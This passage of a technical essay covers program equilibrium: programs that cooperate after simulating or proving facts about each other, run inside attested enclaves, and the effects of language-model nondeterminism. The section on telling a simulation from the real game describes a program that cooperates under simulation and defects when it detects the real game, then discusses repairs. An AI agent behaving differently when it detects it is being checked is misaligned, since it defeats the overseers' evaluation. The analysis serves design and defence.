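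Some agreements become possible if a program simulates its opponent more than once. In another example from the same paper, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who then receives $6 and either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program sends the money if one simulation shows player 2's program returning the $4. If player 2's program keeps everything with probability q, player 2's expected payoff in dollars is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). At q = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 player 2 gets from always returning the $4. If player 1's program instead requires player 2's program to return the $4 in two simulations with independent random numbers, the expected payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2.

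### A shared random source for two enclaves

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two enclaves can each use their own random numbers. For joint lotteries, or games like the one with the pirates, they need a shared list of random numbers. In the model of Cooper and colleagues, this list is given as an input.

The players must not see the list of shared numbers before their programs are fixed. Suppose player 1 learns that the first number is below e. Player 2's program will cooperate without simulating anything, so player 1 can switch to a program that defects and get 3. If player 1 keeps the honest program in all other cases, its average payoff is 2 + e. A program fixed in advance to defect whenever the first number is below e gains nothing, because player 2's program simulates that situation in the other cases and punishes the defection.

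One possible source of shared randomness is a public number that appears after both programs are fixed, such as the hash of a future blockchain block. It is easy to use, but the hosts see it too and can abort if they expect to lose. A block producer with a stake in the game might also discard a block with an unfavorable hash. Each player could instead contribute a secret number, but the last to reveal could still quit.

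Keeping the list inside the enclaves is safer. After checking each other's quotes, the enclaves can agree on a secret key over an encrypted connection. Each enclave then produces the same list by hashing the key with 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the hosts see only the resulting actions. To prevent a host from restarting the exchange until it gets a favourable key, the tokens should already be locked under the programs' control, and the hash should include a challenge posted after the key is fixed. The scheme fails if a host can read its enclave's memory.

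DiGiovanni and Clifton use a shared device instead of a list. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, the device detects how deeply each call is nested and gives every program the same output at the same depth. That would be hard to build with enclaves, because nothing outside an enclave can detect how deeply the simulations inside it are nested. A list avoids this problem because the programs shorten it themselves.

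### Telling a simulation from the real game

Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete proof of how the simulated program behaves. This holds only if the program can't distinguish the simulation from the real game. In the model of Cooper and colleagues, simulated programs receive the same kinds of input as real ones and can't tell that they are in a simulation. With attestation, a program often can. (This is an inference from how attestation works, not a published result.)

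When player 2's enclave simulates player 1's program, the processor is still running player 2's enclave. Any quote the processor signs contains player 2's measurement, so the simulated program can't get a genuine quote with its own measurement. The simulated program also doesn't have the private key to player 1's token, because that key never leaves player 1's enclave.

Player 1 can exploit this with a program that generates a random number and requests a quote covering it. The program defects if the quote is genuine and contains the program's own measurement, and otherwise cooperates. Because the random number is new each time, player 2's enclave can't reuse an old quote from player 1 in the simulation.

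Player 2's program simulates this program, observes cooperation and cooperates. Player 1 then defects in the real game and gets 3, while player 2 gets −1. Here x is 0 whatever the value of e. If both players submit such programs, both defect. The simulating program misses the trick because it checks only behaviour. Anyone who read the code would notice it, and CliqueBot would reject the program because its measurement is different.

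Even imperfect recognition of the real game can prevent cooperation from being an equilibrium. Suppose player 1's program always recognises the real game, but mistakes a simulation for it with probability b. Defecting whenever the program believes the game is real saves player 1 a payoff of 1, but lowers player 2's probability of cooperating by (1 − e)b, which reduces player 1's expected payoff by 3(1 − e)b. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if this loss is at least 1. At e = 0.1, player 1's program would have to mistake at least 37% of simulations for the real game.

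The trick also undermines Oesterheld's argument for cooperating with an unconditional cooperator. A program with a genuine quote can rule out being in a simulation, so it can safely defect.

### Repairs

The simulator could supply fake quotes signed with a substitute key, but the program can detect them because its code has to contain the manufacturer's public key to defend against its own host.

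A better solution is to divide each attested program into a shell and a decision part. The shell holds the private key, checks quotes and signs the result. The decision part receives only the two programs' texts and some random numbers, and returns an action. Other programs simulate only the decision part, which has no keys or quotes even in the real game. The two players must use exactly the same shell, as with CliqueBot, but they can write their decision parts independently.

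The shell must also hide less obvious clues that a run is a simulation. A simulation may run more slowly than the real game or have less memory, so the decision part should have no clock and every run should have the same memory limit. The shell should start all nested runs itself, so that they don't use up the memory of the run that requested them. The AGORA service described earlier checks that a program stays within its assigned memory, which is part of what such a shell requires.

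A technique from Cooper and colleagues could help here. In their version with a shared list, a simulated program may also read private random numbers. The simulator can't determine in general whether the program's action depends on these numbers, so it checks only whether the program reads them. If it does, the simulator replaces the action with a special symbol, which other programs can punish. A simulator in an enclave could treat any request for a quote or key the same way.

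The players could also put both decision parts in a single enclave that controls both tokens. The enclave would run the real and simulated copies under the same conditions and sign only the final actions. This resembles the joint simulation device that Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2024, and it restores Tennenholtz's shared computer. However, if either player owns the machine, the other's token is only as safe as the hardware.

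### Language models that answer differently each time

If a language model makes a program's decision, the program may act differently in the real game than in a simulation, even if it is honest and has no way to recognise a simulation. A language model normally draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always choose the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

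Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test with Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. The researchers asked it 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

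The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the calculations behind an answer normally give the same result when repeated with exactly the same set of requests, although many engineers blame the variation on the unpredictable timing of parallel processors.

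The number of requests the server processes together varies between runs. The best way to divide the additions among the processor's cores depends on the size of this batch, so the order of addition changes with the number of other users. The difference in the result is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model outputs.

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slowed the system. A job of 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

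A program game could avoid this source of variation more simply by processing one request at a time. Each enclave makes only a few decisions, so the loss of speed may be acceptable. But the simulation runs on player 2's machine and the real program on player 1's, and Thinking Machines warn that a different graphics processor or software version may still change the numbers. The players should therefore agree to use the same graphics processor and software version.

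The host can also exploit the variation. If it controls how many other requests the server handles, it can try several batch sizes and keep the answer it prefers. This is another way to rerun a program until it gives the desired output, and it works even if the program uses no random numbers.

### How errors build up in nested simulations

Suppose each run of a program flips its action with probability d, independently of the other runs. CliqueBot acts only once, so two copies each cooperate with probability 1 − d. In a chain of simulations, an error in one run carries up to every run above it unless another error reverses it.

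Let c be the probability that a simulating program cooperates against a copy of itself. Before any error in its own run, it intends to cooperate with probability e + (1 − e)c. It carries out that intention with probability 1 − d and does the opposite with probability d, so

c = d + (1 − 2d)(e + (1 − e)c).

Solving for c gives

c = (d + e − 2de) / (e + 2d − 2de).

With d = 0.01, cooperation falls to about 92% at e = 0.1 and 66% at e = 0.01, compared with 99% for CliqueBot. In the Feynman test, the rarer answer at the first point of disagreement appeared 0.8% of the time. An error rate near 1% is therefore possible when two answers are close, though this figure doesn't measure how often a model would change a decision.

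| e | Average number of runs | Cooperation when d = 0.01 | Payoff to an unconditional defector when d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 66% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 92% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 97% | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 98% | 1.8 |

A larger e makes the chain shorter and limits the effect of errors, but it also makes defection more profitable.

Programs that never forgive are more sensitive to errors. Suppose two programs with a shared list defect if either player has defected at any earlier simulated step. At e = 0.1 there are on average nine earlier steps, each with two actions, and an error in any of these actions triggers defection. If the programs store and reuse their simulated results, they cooperate about 84% of the time.

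Errors also break the equilibrium between two of Oesterheld's programs. At d = 0.01 and e = 0.1, each player gets about 1.83. If player 1 switches to an unconditional cooperator, player 2's program encounters fewer defections and cooperates about 98% of the time, which raises player 1's payoff to about 1.95. Player 2 could then do better by defecting, because player 1's program no longer reacts to defection. Player 1's gain from switching rises from 0.12 at e = 0.1 to 0.62 at e = 0.01.

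The original pair is an exact equilibrium only if a player gains nothing by cooperating either more or less often, which requires

3(1 − 2d)(1 − e) = 1.

With d = 0.01, this gives an e of about 0.66. The two programs then cooperate 98.5% of the time, but an unconditional defector gets the same payoff as an honest player, so nothing discourages defection. Removing the errors is therefore better than adjusting e to compensate for them.

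Players who can't remove every error can at least avoid simulating exact copies. Filan suggested a program that first compares the two texts, cooperates if they match, and simulates the other program only if they differ. With d = 0.01, identical copies cooperate 99% of the time, the same rate as CliqueBot. Versions with different text can still cooperate, but at e = 0.1 they do so only about 92% of the time.

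## Programs that prove facts about each other

A simulation shows how the other program acts in one run, but that program may act differently if it detects that it is in the real game. A proof can cover every run, including the one in which the program holds a genuine attestation quote.

### Defecting unless there is a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch and colleagues limit their version to proofs of at most k characters. Duclaux and colleagues call this version DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The dishonest agent in Stiennon's example put this program on display.

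The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians encode programs and proofs as numbers, which lets them write statements about programs and proofs in the language of arithmetic.

If these axioms prove only true statements, DupocBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. With the payoffs used here, a player facing DupocBot gets 2 by submitting a program that DupocBot can prove will cooperate, and at most 0 by submitting any other. Two DupocBots are therefore an equilibrium if they cooperate with each other.

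Both programs cooperate if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, about 95% expected the proof search to fail and both programs to defect.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true", it can also prove p. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the system could prove that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof, it could prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system therefore can't prove, in general, that the statements it proves are true.

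For programs that act on proofs, however, "if it has a proof, it is true" can describe the code. Vladimir Slepnev first used this to show that two FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues present the argument for two separately written programs. Let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and B the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1, and write □A for "A has a proof".

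1. Program 1's code shows that □B implies A, because program 1 cooperates if B has a proof. Likewise, □A implies B.
2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. Putting these together, □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof. Both programs find proofs of the parts they need and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues explain how this works for two DupocBots. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then prove both Ψ and the fact that Ψ has a proof, and together these give a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This reasoning is itself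 a proof of Ψ, so both programs cooperate.

When proofs have a length limit, every step of the argument has to fit within it, and a proof that a statement is provable may be longer than the proof of the statement itself. Critch therefore proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with limit k. Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof within a certain length, then p(k) is true. If that length grows fast enough compared with the number of digits in k, then p(k) has a proof for every k above some threshold.

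One general proof covers all these values of k, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, and a billion has only 30 binary digits. The proof therefore fits within the limit when k is large.

Critch also proved that two different programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, as long as each program's proof-search limit is large enough and increases with the length of the other's code. A DupocBot written in Python can therefore cooperate with one written in C++. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, the two programs can also use different proof systems if these have enough in common.

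### Variants of the proof-searching program

CupodBot reverses the rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Critch and colleagues show that two copies defect against each other when k is large, because the Löb argument now applies to defection. This happens even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot.

The programs can also randomise. Each looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. Two copies of such a program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% when q is 0.99. Errors don't build up as they do in a chain of simulations, because each program acts only once.

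Like Oesterheld's simulating program, FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a mistake, and compare it to infecting friends with a cold to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against an unconditional defector. Two PrudentBots cooperate if the proof of defection can also use the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

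### What the Lean formalisation settles

Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof. Earlier work had assumed that the proof system could confirm one of its own proofs with a second proof whose length is proportional to that of the first. For a specific system, Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, in which the second proof's length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in the length of the first, and showed that this is enough for the theory. This step took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

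They also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same limit k. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and making this swap throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but another result shows that it defects against every program when k is large. If it defects, "if I cooperate" is false, so the conditional is true whatever the other program does. A proof that it defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem it does.

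### What remains open about proof length

Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed.

For example, one program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot the search fails, so the program cooperates. To verify this, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that no proof of at most k characters shows DupocBot to be CupodBot. If DupocBot's proof exists, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects even though the other program cooperates.

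A sound proof system can't always prove within k characters that a search for a proof of at most k characters has failed. Consider a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. A sound system therefore has no such proof, and the program defects. If the system could always prove within k characters that a search had failed, it could prove within that limit that this program defects, which is impossible.

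The outcomes of the nine pairings depend on whether the system can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that the length of such a proof must be at least n raised to some positive power, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough. The answer determines, for instance, whether two PrudentBots with the same limit cooperate.

The question doesn't affect cooperation between DupocBots, and it has little effect on the populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated. With full transparency, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation under the less favourable answer, and 959 did under the other.

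The theorems show that a large enough k exists but do not calculate it, which leaves a practical gap. Duclaux and colleagues consider the searches impractical to run, so they prove what the programs would do.

### A statement that holds whatever the host does

Nobody can prove that an attested program will cooperate, because its host can stop it or make it defect by showing it the wrong opponent. A weaker statement allows for both. Call it W₂: whatever host 2 does, every signed output of program 2 that names program 1 as its opponent is "cooperate". W₁ is the same statement with the roles exchanged. (No published work appears to apply Löb's theorem to attested programs, so the argument below is an inference from the published theorems, and the payoffs are arithmetic.)

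Once program 1 has checked program 2's text against program 2's measurement, it searches for a proof of W₂ that is at most k characters long. It signs "cooperate" if it finds one and "defect" otherwise, and its output includes program 2's measurement. Program 2 does the same with W₁.

1. Suppose W₂ has a proof within the limit. Host 1 can stop program 1, restart it or run copies. Every run that searches for W₂ and reaches an output has found the proof, so it signs "cooperate". A run that the host stops signs nothing. W₁ is therefore true.
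2. By the same reasoning, a proof of W₁ makes W₂ true.
3. A proof of "W₁ and W₂" gives a proof of each part. If the combined proof is short enough to leave room for this step, it therefore makes "W₁ and W₂" true.
4. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, "W₁ and W₂" has a proof that both programs can find when k is large.

If both hosts supply the right texts and let the programs finish, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.

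Step 1 depends on how the program handles interruptions. If the search stopped after a set time, the host could pause the program until the time ran out and collect a signed "defect". The search limit must therefore be set in characters, and a program that runs out of memory must sign nothing.

Critch and colleagues had already shown that proving another weaker statement can be enough. Their program CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate when k is large, and so do CIMCIC and DupocBot.

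### Exploiting the proof by staying silent

W₂ is true of a program that never signs anything. The proof is short, so program 1 finds it and cooperates. The table shows what happens under two settlement rules, with program 1's payoff first. In the last column, the contract cancels the game if an output is missing and otherwise carries out both actions.

| Program 2 | Program 1's action | Missing output counts as defection | Missing output cancels the game |
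|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a proof of W₁ | Cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Never outputs anything | Cooperates | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Always defects | Defects | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If silence counts as defection, the silent program gains 1 and x is 0, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Program 1 could also require a proof that program 2 will produce an output if its host lets it run. That would exclude the silent program, but player 2 could still submit the honest program and withhold its output.

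If the contract cancels the game when an output is missing, a program gains nothing by withholding its output, and the proof rules out defection. In the token game, the proof would be unnecessary if the contract moved both tokens or neither, because a program that always cooperates would be safe. A proof is useful when the contract can detect that an output has arrived but cannot check whether it is cooperative, as with an encrypted file.

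Under the cancellation rule, the programs can also be much simpler. When it has no proof, program 1 can withhold its signature instead of signing "defect", and a defector still gets no more than 0. Program 1 can then sign only "cooperate", so W₁ follows directly from its code and doesn't depend on program 2. If program 2 works the same way, the argument isn't circular and doesn't need Löb's theorem.

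The simpler program doesn't have to search either. Host 1 can give it a proof of W₂, which it only has to check. If the host withholds the proof, its program signs nothing. If the program instead signed "defect" whenever it received no proof, its host could obtain a defection by withholding the proof, and W₁ would be false. To prevent this, the original version has to complete its search before signing "defect". With an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, and a useful proof is probably much longer. Critch and colleagues point out that the search is quick if the right proof comes first, but an unsuccessful search still has to try every candidate.

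### What a proof has to cover

W₂ must hold for the file that the processor measured. A proof about the source code isn't enough, because the compiler might introduce an error. The players need either a proof about the machine code or a second proof that the compiler preserved the program's meaning.

If the enclave is a whole virtual machine, the decision program is only a small part of its software. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which concerns confidential safety audits of AI models, lists the parts as firmware, kernel, init system, container software and application. A vulnerability in any of these can defeat the enclave's protection. Less has to be proved about a small program in an SGX enclave, but the proof must allow for every response a hostile operating system could return.

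The proof also has to cover everything that leaves the enclave. A program might sign only "cooperate" and still leak the private key that controls its token, and the program's owner could then use that key to defect.

Finally, the proof needs a model of what the hardware lets the host do. In *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026) built an abstract model of AMD's technology and checked security properties on it. They note that the technology often operates without formal assurances. A proof that assumes protected memory doesn't apply to a machine whose owner has attached a device like DDRop.

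### Verified enclave software so far

Researchers have verified parts of this chain, mostly the enclave systems rather than the applications that rely on them. *Cerisier* (2026) reviews this work. The developers of Komodo, an enclave system, proved properties of how information flows into and out of enclaves. Nunes and colleagues verified hardware and software components of another system, VRASED, but Bognar and colleagues later found several errors in that verification. Neither the Komodo nor the VRASED project tried to prove that an application uses attestation correctly.

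*Cerisier* provides a logic for proving such facts about applications. The logic applies to capability machines, processors on which a program can access memory only through pointers that carry unforgeable permissions. Intel's and AMD's server processors work differently, so these proofs don't transfer to them directly. No one appears to have published a proof of a statement like W₂ for a program on commercial attestation hardware.

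### Proofs written by AI

AI has already made long proofs easier to write. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues, and the formalisation took about two months. Lean's kernel checks every theorem, so readers don't have to trust the agents, but they still have to check that the theorems mean what they should. In this project, that meaning depends on ten definitions and an existing library of mathematical logic.

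AI-written proofs suit attested programs well, because a player's program can check the other player's proof without knowing who wrote it. But the theorems in the Lean project concern short programs in an idealised language, so they are stronger evidence that AI can write long proofs than that it can verify compiled enclave software.

AI also doesn't remove the need for a correct hardware model and a correct statement of W₂. If the model leaves out a way for the private key to escape, a program with a flawless proof may still leak it. Both players have to agree on the model and the statement beforehand, and each has a reason to look for gaps that favour it.

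### Programs that contain large neural networks

Duclaux and colleagues still see a gap between their toy programs and large neural networks such as language models. They expect help from interpretability research, which tries to identify the computations inside a network, but they don't report any proofs about such networks.

The difficulty is that W₂ covers every input the host might supply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. That is too many to check one by one, so a proof needs a general reason why the network cooperates on all of them. Programmers usually have such reasons in mind when they write ordinary code, but training produces weights without recording any.

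Fixing the prompt leaves only one computation to check, but it is large. A network with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token. At ten characters per operation, writing them all out in a proof would take two trillion characters per token. Running the network again would take far less work, but that would be a simulation rather than a proof, and rounding differences between machines could change the answer.

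A measured wrapper can avoid the problem, because the proof can treat the network like the host, as something that might return anything. Suppose the network decides only whether to play, and the wrapper then either signs "cooperate" or sends nothing. W₂ holds no matter what the network returns, so the players need a proof only about the wrapper and the software that protects it. If sending nothing cancels the game, the network can still reject a bad deal, but it can't defect.
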